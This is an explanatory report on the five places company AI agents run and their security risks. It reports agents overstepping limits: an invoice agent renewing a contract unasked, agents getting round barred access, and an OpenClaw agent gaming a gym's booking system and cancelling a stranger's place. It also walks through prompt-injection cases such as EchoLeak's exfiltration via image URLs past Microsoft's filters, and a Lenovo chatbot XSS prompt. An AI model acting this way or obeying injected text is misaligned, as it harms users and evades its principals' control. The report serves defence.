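# Where AI agents run in a company and where their security risk lies

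## What a company's AI agents are and the five places they run

An AI agent is software in which a language model, working in a loop, chooses actions that tools then carry out. A plain chatbot returns text to a person, while an agent can also send an email, edit a file, change a customer record or make a payment. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, gather research and handle routine office tasks. By mid-2025, 62% of respondents in a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of agent products (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

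The word "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, told the US standards agency NIST that it covers assistants that run code, agents that browse the web, coding agents and groups of agents working together, and that each needs different security controls. Which controls suit an agent depends in good part on where it runs. On a company laptop, an agent usually works with an employee's own logins, and the IT department can inspect it. On a software vendor's servers, the vendor keeps the logs. On an employee's home computer, the company may not know that the agent exists. A company's agents run in five kinds of place, or deployment surfaces: products it offers to customers, business software it buys, computers it manages, its own servers and software pipelines, and devices it does not control.

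### One invoice, step by step

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, includes the example of an agent that handles supplier invoices. A supplier might email an invoice for €4,200.

The agent starts when the email arrives. Its harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions, tools and execution environment, combines the standing instructions the company wrote, a description of each available tool and the text of the email into a single prompt. The model returns a request to look up the purchase order. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The model then requests the vendor record, then a payment, and the cycle continues until the model returns a closing message instead of a tool request. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, calls this cycle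 the reasoning loop. Each pass can add more outside text to the prompt.

The model only produces text. The harness turns that text into actions, using whatever credentials the company has supplied. Anthropic therefore separates four layers (model, tools, harness and execution environment) and argues that the harness and the environment have the most influence on how much damage a failure causes. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. A fooled model can do little damage in a sandbox, but it can do a great deal if it can see much of the file system and has a store of passwords. OpenAI's guide points out that a harness does not provide a sandbox by itself.

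Agents reach many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides access to a data source or application, and any agent that supports the protocol can connect to it. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented the standard as a replacement for custom-built connections, and 20 of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index now support it. These connections also create security risks. An MCP server for accounting software may offer both "read an invoice" and "change a supplier's bank details", and approving the connection can give the agent access to both. If another organization or person hosts the server, they can also change what it does after the connection is approved.

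Now suppose the supplier's email also contains a line in white type on a white background, stating that the supplier's bank details have changed, that the vendor record needs updating before payment, and that the reply should include copies of last year's invoices. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, traces the problem to how models take in text. The company's instructions and the supplier's email reach the model as one sequence, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Willison, a software developer, named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also mixes trusted and untrusted text.

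Stealing data this way requires three things, which Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The invoice agent has all three, and its email tool alone might provide them. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, and outside communication is generally the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which reached ordinary accounts in June 2026, limits outbound network requests but doesn't remove injected text. Diverting a payment requires only hostile text and the ability to pay, so an agent that lacks one of the three can still send money to a thief.

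It is hard to say how often injection still works against the best-defended agents. In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried 72 injection scenarios on coding agents as they stood in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where software screens actions instead of the user constantly approving them. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He also described an attack that he doubted any such screening could catch, in which a software package's test instructions include a command that fetches a second, malicious package. The test result also does not apply to an invoice agent with a different model and harness.

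### What a valid credential leaves open

In OpenAI's version of the invoice story, which involves no attacker, the agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The company may well permit both the vendor and the amount, but the renewal is a contract with legal consequences that nobody asked the agent to enter into. An employee would recognise the new commitment and refer it to a manager. Conventional software would stop because the renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that renewing the subscription helps with its task and pay for it.

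A credential determines whether a program can get into a system, but not whether a particular action belongs to the task, which depends on who asked for what. In two more cases from Anthropic, an agent without email access passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, and another agent works out salaries despite being barred from the personnel system. It uses budget documents, offer letters and public information, all of which it has permission to read. NIST's definition of a security incident covers events "without lawful authority", and it is doubtful that either case qualifies. The usual alarms don't help because they detect stolen passwords and strange logins, and the agents' logins are genuine.

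### The five places

The invoice agent could run on any of the five surfaces, and its risks would change with each move.

If the company sells bookkeeping software, it might build the agent into its product. The agent then serves people outside the company, and anyone with an account can send it messages. The company also needs tenant isolation, which stops one customer of a shared service from reaching another's data.

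The accounts team might instead switch on an agent in a vendor's business software, such as Salesforce's Agentforce or Microsoft 365 Copilot. The vendor runs the agent, and the company chooses from the settings the vendor offers.

A clerk might run the agent on a managed endpoint, which is a laptop, desktop or phone whose settings and software the company can inspect and enforce. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work, runs on such devices. Its loop runs directly on the device, while the code the agent writes runs in an isolated virtual machine. Administrators can limit what the agent may do with device-management settings that Anthropic provides.

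A backend agent is one that a company's engineers write themselves and host on the company's servers, in its cloud accounts or in its software pipelines. It often runs with no person present, and it may have a workload identity, which belongs to a running program rather than a person. Agents in Slack, the workplace chat service, show the difference between backend agents and agents in business software. According to Anthropic, a company that builds a Slack bot on the Claude API hosts the bot and holds its keys, whereas Claude Tag, Anthropic's ready-made Slack agent, normally runs in a sandbox at Anthropic under its own identity.

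Lastly, the clerk might install OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on a computer at home and connect it to the work mailbox. The connection could be an OAuth grant, a permission held as a token that lets one application act in another without the user's password. The company's device tools can't detect the agent there, because tools that rely on management software cannot see or manage a device without it, as NIST's *Managed Devices* entry explains. If the company never approved the agent, it is a shadow agent. Shadow agents can also run on managed laptops and in business software.

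| Surface | Who controls the device or server | Whose identity the agent uses | Untrusted inputs | Who holds the logs | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer products | The company, often on a cloud supplier's machines | The company's service identity, acting for a customer | Customers' messages and uploads, web pages | The company, and its suppliers for their parts | The company |
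| Business software | The vendor | An employee's, or one that the platform assigns | Emails, shared documents, web forms, records from other connected software | The vendor, which decides what the company sees | The vendor, and the company through the vendor's settings |
| Managed computers | The company, through device management | Usually the employee's | Code and packages, web pages, emails, output from MCP servers | The device, the company's security tools and the agent's provider | The employee, or IT staff remotely |
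| Servers, cloud systems and pipelines | The company, on its own or rented machines | A workload identity, or authority that a user delegates | Support tickets, proposed code changes, retrieved documents, other agents' output | The company, if it set up logging | The company's engineers |
| Devices outside company control | The employee or another outsider | The employee's, through saved logins and OAuth grants | Personal and work messages, web pages, downloaded add-ons | The device's owner and the agent's provider; the company has only its own systems' records | The device's owner; the company can only cut off access to its systems |

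These arrangements are typical, but individual products differ. The last column is the least reliable. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of 30 products. Four others run autonomously but had no documented way to stop them, and some enterprise platforms only allow halting every agent or withdrawing the deployment. Owning the machine may not be enough to stop an agent quickly either. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, an OpenClaw user describes failing to stop the agent from a phone as it emptied an inbox, and running to the Mac mini that hosted it.

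### Three measures of exposure

OpenAI's guide proposes three measures of how much harm an agent can do, which depends on more than where it runs. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data, systems, actions and destinations available to it. Its *effective blast radius* is the harm it could still do despite enforced controls. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most consequential thing it can finish before another person or system must make an independent decision.

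For the invoice agent, the reachable surface includes the inbox, purchase orders, vendor records, payment system and outgoing mail. If the payment system refuses any sum above €5,000 and pays only into accounts on file, the blast radius shrinks but the reachable surface stays the same. If the agent can also edit vendor records, however, it could add a thief's account, which would remove most of the protection. The maximum completed effect is then a €5,000 payment to the thief, or a whole night of such payments if their number isn't capped. Telling the agent in its prompt to pay only known suppliers would not change this maximum, because the model may not follow the instruction.

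OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before a reply goes out limits which replies the agent can send, but by then it has already read sensitive records, and these could still leave the company by another permitted route.

All this depends on a real independent decision, and a person clicking "approve" may not be making one. In an Anthropic study published in August 2026 and summarised by Willison, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic says auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions, letting about one in nine through.

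The guide also divides agents by who operates them. For *enterprise-managed* agents, the company runs the environment, credentials and access controls, while a model provider processes model requests and the data in them. For *platform-managed* agents, a provider runs the platform and harness, and does more of the work of securing the service and keeping tenants apart. The company is still responsible for who may use the agent, which data it reaches and when the agent needs approval. A task can involve both kinds of management. For example, a provider's remote harness may call a connector inside the company's network, and the company is still responsible for securing that connector.

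Agents in business software fit the platform-managed description, while those on managed computers and in backend systems are mostly enterprise-managed. Agents in customer products can be either. An OpenClaw installation on a clerk's home computer falls outside both categories, since neither the company nor a platform provider runs it.

### Other ways to sort agents

Zenity, a company that sells agent security, also counts five types, but not the same five. It sorts largely by who built the system and with what:

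- assistants that vendors embed in business software
- agents that business staff assemble with low-code tools
- pipelines that engineers write
- agents on devices, mainly for coding
- models that a company trains or fine-tunes itself

Zenity usefully separates embedded assistants from staff-built agents. Both run in business software, but staff-built agents often go live without a security review, and their makers may understand the workflow well but have a poor grasp of the permissions. Zenity has no category for products sold to customers and does not distinguish company laptops from personal ones. Its fifth type is a component an agent might use, not an agent itself, and Zenity acknowledges that a clean model does not make an agent secure. Zenity also says that most large enterprises run all five types, but gives no data to support this.

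*Islands of Agents* (Mogull, 2026) sorts agents by who the principal is, meaning the person or program on whose authority the agent acts, and by who controls the identity system. Mogull is chief analyst at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A personal desktop agent effectively acts as the user, with nearly all of the user's permissions. Coding agents are a narrower case, although a developer's credentials may give access to production systems far beyond the laptop. The vendor controls identity for agents in business software, and the company often cannot tell whether the agent is acting as a user or as the platform. Agents that a company builds for itself either act on behalf of a particular user or are autonomous and need their own identity.

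That last division is finer than any in the five-surface map, and it is useful because an agent limited to what one analyst may see is much less exposed than one with standing access to everything. But sorting by identity groups OpenClaw on a home computer with a desktop agent on a company machine, because both act as the user, even though the company can inspect and shut down only the agent on its own machine. This scheme also leaves out customers.

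The AI Agent Index sorts 30 products, as of 31 December 2025, by interface: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise workflow platforms. These groups differ in the actions they can take. Browser agents click, type and navigate on web pages. Enterprise agents commonly update records through connectors to customer databases. Command-line agents such as Claude Code, which the Index files under chat, edit files and run terminal commands.

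The Index also grades autonomy from L1, where the user directs each step, to L5, where the user can only watch. Chat assistants operate at L1 to L3 and browser agents at L4 to L5. On enterprise platforms, a person designs the agent at L1 or L2, but once deployed it often runs at L3 to L5, triggered by a new email or a database change. In HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, actions require approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers can run in the background without approval. Command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, while some browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying.

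Staufer and colleagues compare more products on the same terms than any other source here, but they say little about where a given company's agent runs, and the same product can run in several places. They leave out companies' internal agents and specialised ones, which excludes most of the backend surface. They also rely on public documents, so although they found documented sandboxing or virtual-machine isolation for only 9 of 30 products, some of the other 21 may have it too.

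### Two hard cases

An agent is hard to sort by place when its parts are in different places. For example, a developer at a company laptop can type a command that starts a Claude Code session in the cloud. According to Anthropic's documentation, the session runs by default on a virtual machine that Anthropic manages. That machine typically copies the code from GitHub, the code-hosting service, and keeps working after the laptop closes. The developer's GitHub credentials stay on Anthropic's servers, outside the virtual machine, and a proxy attaches them to each request. An owner of the company's account can switch cloud sessions off.

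This agent belongs with business software, even though it started on a managed computer. The company's laptop tools can record the command that started it, but not the work that follows. If the code has no remote copy, Claude Code bundles the local repository at launch and uploads it from the laptop, including uncommitted changes to tracked files. On macOS and Linux, but not on native Windows, the upload leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of passwords and keys.

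The classification can change without the developer noticing much. A company can run the same sessions on its own machines, inside its own network, which makes them backend agents. The arrangement is still a hybrid, because Anthropic runs the queue and stores the transcript. A developer can also move a cloud session to the laptop's terminal and continue there. ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI product from July 2026, has a similar split under one name. OpenAI says that it runs in the cloud on web and mobile, and that the desktop app can also use local files (quoted in Willison, 2026). A workable rule is to classify a session by where its actions execute and who controls that place, and to check again when the session moves.

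The other hard case is an approved agent in an unapproved account. Suppose a company pays for Claude, and an employee connects their work Gmail account to a personal Claude account. The model and software may be identical to the approved version, but Anthropic warns that the connection moves company information outside the organisation's controls. The company's administrators cannot see into that account or switch it off. This is a shadow agent, and it belongs with uncontrolled devices even when the employee is using a company laptop. The case does not quite fit the five-surface map, because the company lacks control of the account rather than the hardware.

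A personal account does not always have this effect. Microsoft lets people use a personal Copilot subscription on work documents, but file access stays tied to the work account, the company's policies still apply and the actions can be audited. Microsoft says the personal subscription cannot be used to ask about other files in the organisation. Administrators can also block this use entirely. The category depends on which account governs the data and the records. Here that is the work account, and the personal account supplies little more than the licence, so this use stays within business software.

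Companies can try to block personal accounts at the network. With tenant restrictions, the company's web proxy adds a list of approved organisations to each request, and Anthropic refuses accounts outside those organisations. This works only for traffic that passes through the proxy, and the government version of Claude applies no restriction when the list is absent. OpenAI offers similar blocking for ChatGPT's apps on managed devices that carry the right certificates. Neither control covers a home laptop on a home connection. Anthropic also has a separate setting that blocks connecting work accounts to personal Claude accounts. It acts on the corporate identity at sign-in, so it doesn't depend on the proxy, but it covers only connectors, and an employee can still paste the supplier's invoice into a personal chat.

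## Agents built into customer products, 2022 to 2026

For years, customer-service chatbots could answer simple questions but could not act on customers' accounts. Customers who wanted to move money or change their details had to go through an employee, who decided whether to allow it. When companies added language models to these chatbots, their main worry was that the model might damage their reputation by giving a false or embarrassing answer, according to *When AI Agents Take Actions* (Willing, 2026).

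The best-known wrong answer dates from November 2022, when Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the reply, Moffatt could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the reply also linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute flights at full fare and applied for the reduction without success. An Air Canada representative later conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

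In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot, which was part of the airline's website, as a separate legal entity. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and could not explain why customers should check one part of its site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

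This was a chatbot, not an agent, and the airline's staff handled the refund. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't establish that it used a language model. The harm was limited to what one customer did because of one answer.

### When the chatbot can act

An agent in the same position could look up the booking, issue the refund or cancel the flight. Anyone who can open the website can message the agent, including people without an account and people who want to steal from account holders. The agent also tends to access the company's systems with a service credential that belongs to the product, not the customer. Because the product serves every customer, that credential often gives access to every customer's record.

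Suppose a traveller gives an airline's agent someone else's booking number and asks for a refund to a new card. The agent sends the request under the airline's credential, and the booking system issues the refund because the request came from a trusted program with permission to make refunds. Unless ordinary code checks that the person in the chat owns the booking, the only safeguard is the model's judgement of the traveller's story. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone can induce to use its broader permissions on their behalf.

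In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant to "resolve account problems" (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). Krebs on Security (2026) described a Telegram video in which hackers claimed to show how to abuse it to take over Instagram accounts. The attacker used a VPN to appear to be near the victim's home town, started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the attacker reset the password. Attackers defaced the Obama White House's account with pro-Iranian images and took short account names that they could resell.

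The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the company's filing in Maine, which Gizmodo covered in *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Meta reported in the filing that 20,225 people were potentially affected. The true number may be lower, according to SecurityWeek, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of those resets. The New York Times reported that about 34,000 users were affected and that roughly 20,000 of them had their accounts compromised, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts*. Meta and the hackers agree that two-factor authentication kept attackers out.

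Meta told Nebraska's attorney general in an *Incident Notification* (2026) that the tool itself "worked properly" and that a bug in a separate code path failed to check that the email address matched the one on the account. This is fair as far as the model goes. A web form with the same missing check would have given away the same accounts, and nothing Meta or the hackers published suggests that anyone had to trick the assistant rather than just ask. But customers deal with the whole tool, and a recovery tool that gives strangers access to accounts is not working. In the older arrangement that Willing describes, a member of staff would have decided whether to grant access, but here neither the model nor the code behind it made that decision.

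### Keeping customers apart

Tenant isolation can fail in document search. In the bookkeeping product, a user's question usually triggers a search of stored documents, and the product adds the best matches to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search scores each passage by how closely its meaning or wording matches the question, regardless of which firm owns it. If a user at one firm asks what office cleaning costs and the closest match is another firm's cleaning contract, the product adds that contract to the prompt, and the answer may reveal its price.

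Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, state what a safe search may return. For a query *q* from a user *u* over a document store *D*, it is the set

{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where θ is the threshold for a good match and *P* is the access policy. Ordinary retrieval applies only the first condition.

Arceo and Narsing, who work at Red Hat, invented three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each and some overlap in topic. They tested the search with and without a permission filter, and ran the agent's loop either in the client's software or on the server, which made four set-ups. In each set-up, they sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked for another's documents. Without the filter, 98% to 100% of these queries returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see, and with it none did.

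They also tried 90 prompt injections on each set-up, such as commands to override the instructions or claims to be someone else. Without the filter, 72 of the 90 exposed another tenant's data when the loop ran in the client, and 56 when it ran on the server. Plain questions leaked data more often than the injections did. With the filter, all 90 failed, because it removes other tenants' passages before the model receives anything.

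A customer who tampers with client software can skip a filter that depends on that software, so it still matters where the loop runs. Running the loop on the server prevents this, but in these tests it added about three seconds per answer. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

A working permission filter returns nothing forbidden, so the zero leakage rate is not very surprising. The filter prevents leaks only if every document carries the right owner's label and the login system assigns each user to the right tenant, and the experiment used a mock login. The experiment is good evidence of how badly unfiltered search leaks, but not of how many real products lack a filter. Filtering too late can also ruin the search. When the database discarded other tenants' passages only after searching, the share of available correct passages that appeared in the top five results fell from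 100% in a store of 100 passages to 0.2% in a store of 50,000, because other tenants' passages had crowded them out. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend databases that apply the filter during the search.

Customers' data can also mix without any search. Products often save the result of a tool call to avoid running it again. If a result is labeled "unpaid invoices, March" without the firm's name, the next firm to ask for March's unpaid invoices gets the first firm's list. Products also save conversations, so a mixed-up session number can give one customer another's history. Even in the right session, an employee who loses access to payroll at noon may still have the morning's payroll figures in the conversation. Arceo and Narsing propose storing saved results and conversations separately for each customer and checking permissions again on every turn. They did not measure leaks through either.

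Asana, which makes project-management software, had an isolation failure in 2025. On 1 May it released an MCP server through which customers could connect AI tools to their projects. On 4 June it found a bug that could expose one organisation's data to MCP users in another, and took the server offline, according to the security company UpGuard (2025). Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, as Nudge Security reports, and there is no sign that anyone exploited it. An editor's note in SANS's *NewsBites* (2025) attributes the exposure to incomplete enforcement of access controls, which can happen in any web service. The AI tools made the clean-up harder, because an agent might have worked another company's tasks into a summary without anyone noticing. The note therefore advised customers to check their AI-generated summaries and answers.

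### Old web flaws and new agent flaws

The well-documented failures in customer products are mostly faults that web developers knew about long before language models. The AI played no part in the failure with the largest headline number. McHire is a hiring platform used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees, and its chatbot, Olivia, collects applicants' details. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into its staff login page by entering "123456" as both username and password. As they recount in *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the request that fetched an applicant's chat contained a number, about 64,185,742 for their own test application. When they lowered the number, they received a stranger's contact details, because the server did not check whether their account was allowed to see that record. This flaw is called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR).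 They had already tried prompt injection on Olivia without success, since the chatbot seemed limited to set replies.

Carroll and Curry put the exposure at more than 64 million applicants. Paradox, the company behind McHire, disputes this in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025). It says most of the records were chats without personal information, and that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained candidates' details. It also says nobody else had used the test account since 2019.

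Lenovo's support chatbot, Lena, had a security flaw that involved both the model and the website around it. In August 2025, Security Boulevard reported in *Flaw in Too-Trusting Lenovo Chatbot Could Have Let Hackers In* that Cybernews researchers had exploited it with a single 400-character prompt. The prompt began with a normal question about a laptop, then asked for the answer in formats that included HTML, the code of web pages, with an image at the end. The reply contained malicious code, and the browser ran it. This is called cross-site scripting, an old flaw that a website can prevent by displaying such text without running it. The code could capture session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in. If a staff member took over the conversation, it could capture theirs too, according to the Cybernews report archived in the AI Incident Database. The model contributed by writing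 the attacker's code into a page that Lenovo's staff would open. Lenovo has since protected its systems.

In June 2025, the security company Cato demonstrated an attack that does depend on an agent. According to Willison's summary, an outsider files a support ticket that contains instructions. When an employee uses an AI tool connected to Atlassian's MCP server to handle the ticket, the agent follows those instructions with the employee's privileges and can copy internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The attack doesn't require a weak password or a missing access check, because the employee is allowed to read that data.

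### When the customer brings the agent

In an August 2026 incident, the agent belonged to the customer rather than to the company whose product it used. An Australian man, whom news reports call Andrew, asked his OpenClaw assistant to book morning gym classes. According to Information Age, it found a way around the booking limit and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the front, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. The API, which lets programs send requests to the booking software, did not check whether a place belonged to the user cancelling it. Andrew asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it could not.

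The story is based on Andrew's account and the agent's messages, which ABC News published. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and many people online doubted him. Neither Anthropic, whose model the assistant reportedly used, nor the developer of the booking software had commented when Engadget published *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, cites the ABC report and mentions no investigation of its own (ASD, 2026).

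The story is technically quite plausible, because the flaw is much like the one at McHire. Carroll and Curry were looking for security flaws when they changed the number, whereas Andrew, if his account is right, only wanted a better place in the queue and did not know the flaw existed. ASD calls this specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that achieves the stated goal but conflicts with what the user intended. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading labs will usually refuse to take such shortcuts, but a gym can't choose which model its customers use.

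The gym also sees very little of what the agent is doing, because the requests arrive under a real customer's login, and the harness, the prompt and any approval settings are on someone else's machine. The gym can firmly control only which requests its software accepts. A booking limit enforced only on the app's booking screen does not stop an agent that calls the API directly.

Moffatt's case made a company responsible for its own chatbot, but it does little to settle who is responsible for a customer's agent. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* lists the user, the software developer, the model provider and the operator of the flawed system as parties that could be responsible, and reports that current law gives limited guidance.

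### Controls for customer products

The most important control is to check the customer's rights in the system that the action affects. The product passes the customer's verified identity with each tool call, and the system holding the booking or account refuses the request if that customer has no right to make it. The check works the same way whether the request comes from a web page, the company's agent or the customer's own agent. Meta says it will add this kind of check to its recovery tool before relaunching it, comparing the email address with existing account information before any reset begins.

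Account recovery remains difficult because a locked-out user cannot prove who they are by logging in. A cautious design would let the agent send links only to contact details already on file and require a slower process for changing those details.

Checks can have bugs, so companies also need limits on transactions. If attackers took over all 20,225 accounts in Meta's count, they averaged about 460 a day for six weeks. An alarm on the total number of resets going to new email addresses might have helped, but a limit per account would not have, since each takeover needed only one reset. Refunds and payments can have caps per transaction, per customer and per day. Actions that are hard to reverse could also take effect after a delay. If the gym's software had held the cancelled place for ten minutes and notified the person who had booked it, they could have reclaimed it.

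Engineers can test isolation between customers by copying Arceo and Narsing's method. They set up two test customers, give each some easily recognized records, then log in as one and try to reach the other's records through search, saved results, old conversations and every tool. Asana's bug appears to date from the server's first release, so a test like this before launch would have had a fair chance of catching it. Tests don't catch every flaw, however. Paradox's penetration tests had missed one that Carroll and Curry found within a few hours.

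Some requests should go to a person, such as large refunds, changes of contact details and complaints that the agent is wrong. Victims of the Instagram attacks said they could not reach anyone to get their accounts back, according to *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* in the Swedish outlet Dagens PS. The handover needs protection too, because an attacker could have used Lena's flaw to reach Lenovo's staff through it. Staff software should therefore treat the conversation as untrusted text. Staff also need to see the underlying account records, because an agent's summary may repeat what a thief told it.

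A company needs records when a customer disputes what its chatbot or agent did. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on, so that defence failed, and because it offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of C$380 each way. An agent's records also need to show what happened in the systems it used, since a message confirming a refund does not prove that the payment system made one. A useful record links the customer's identity, and how the company verified it, to the conversation, the policy in force, each tool call and the affected system's response. These records are also valuable to thieves, and the data that Carroll and Curry reached at McHire was an archive of chats. A company's archive therefore needs the same access checks as its customer accounts, and a date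 for deletion.

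## Agents inside business software, 2023 to 2026

Agents in business software mostly serve employees who have already logged in, so at first they seemed safer than agents that deal with strangers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which went on sale to large companies in November 2023, works with the permissions of the employee using it, so it can draw only on emails and files that employee could already open. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of a flaw in Copilot.

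The weak point was file permissions. Companies had been sharing files online for years, and staff tended to choose whichever setting caused the least trouble. Suppose someone in HR saved a salary spreadsheet in 2019 to a team site open to all staff. The company didn't realise that the figures stayed private only because few people knew the site existed and nobody thought to search it. In 2024 an employee asks Copilot what colleagues in the same grade earn. Copilot searches everything the employee has permission to open, finds the spreadsheet and answers with the figures, even though nobody has changed a permission or broken a rule.

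Over-wide sharing also increases the damage an outsider can do by fooling the assistant. An attacker who steers a junior employee's Copilot can get at whatever that employee can open, which may be one team's folder if the company limits access carefully, or the files of several departments if it doesn't.

### Whose permissions a staff-built agent uses

Business software also lets staff build their own agents without writing code. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce or the automation service Zapier, a person describes a goal in plain language, picks tools from a menu and connects some accounts. Nudge Security's *AI agents 101* (2026) compares this to filling in a form and says developers write only a minority of agents. That is plausible, but the company sells software for finding staff-built agents and gives no count of them.

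The people who build these agents tend to work in sales, HR, finance or support. They often add an agent to an automation that has had access to the company's email or customer records for years. Because the agent uses the automation's existing permission, nobody has to approve a new one, and the security team gets no alert.

The agent needs a credential for each system it uses, which can come from the person sending the request (the asker) or the person who built the agent (the maker). If the agent uses the asker's permissions, each asker signs in, and the agent reaches only what that person may see. If it uses the maker's stored connection, the maker signs in once, the platform keeps the token, and every later request goes out under the maker's login. The stored connection is convenient because nobody else has to set anything up and the agent can run overnight, but it no longer limits the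 agent to what the asker may see, which is the protection that made Copilot seem safe.

A finance manager might build an agent to answer questions about expenses, connect it to the finance system, try it out and share it with the company's 500 other employees. The manager's login allows them to read payroll and supplier contracts and approve payments of up to €10,000.

An employee asks the agent for the hotel limit in Berlin and gets the right answer. The employee then asks what the head of sales earns. Because the agent uses the finance manager's stored connection, the finance system treats the request as the manager's and returns the salary. It would refuse if the agent used the employee's own permissions. Sharing the agent has raised the number of people who can read payroll from one to 501. If the agent also has the payment tool, any of them can try to persuade it to approve a payment.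 An instruction to discuss only expenses would not reliably prevent this.

This is another confused deputy problem, although the person who created it was only trying to save colleagues time. The problem is worse because the finance system's log attributes all 500 people's requests to the manager. If the manager moves to another department, the agent may keep the old access until someone replaces the connection.

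When an agent handles sensitive data, it should use the permissions of the person asking. If it has to run unattended, it can have its own account, with access only to the expenses policy. The manager can then share the agent with all 500 people without giving them access to payroll data.

Zenity found that a single link could trick an employee into creating an agent for an attacker in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, according to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026). If a logged-in employee clicked the link, ChatGPT created the agent, attached the employee's connections to services such as Outlook or Slack, turned off approvals and scheduled the agent to run every hour. The agent then took its tasks from the attacker's emails and replied with the results. The attack worked only on employees who had access to Workspace Agents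 and had already connected at least one application. It relied on cross-site request forgery, an old type of web flaw in which a link makes a logged-in browser send a request that the user did not intend. OpenAI had fixed the ChatGPT flaw by 8 June 2026.

### From an outside email to a data leak

Copilot can read only what the employee has permission to read, but it can follow instructions written by an outsider. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a flaw to Microsoft that they named EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral explain that an attacker with no access to Copilot can send an employee an email that reads like ordinary business text but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee asks Copilot a question and its search retrieves the email along with internal files, Copilot follows the instructions, picks out sensitive information and writes it into the web address of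 an image in its answer. The employee's software then tries to load the image, which sends the information to the attacker.

Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, because the employee doesn't have to open the email or follow a link. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links and a list of approved sources for images. The researchers got past all three, the last through a Microsoft service on the approved list. Copilot could communicate with the outside by displaying an image, which a company that looked only at its tools might have missed because Copilot couldn't send email on its own.

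Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip certain links and embedded images from outside content, and reported options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. When Microsoft and Aim published the flaw on 11 June, there was no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. The study's full title calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but this means that the exploit affected a real product, not that it had a known victim. Researchers had found a similar Copilot flaw in February 2024, which Microsoft fixed that July, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). Unlike EchoLeak, that flaw required the employee to click a link.

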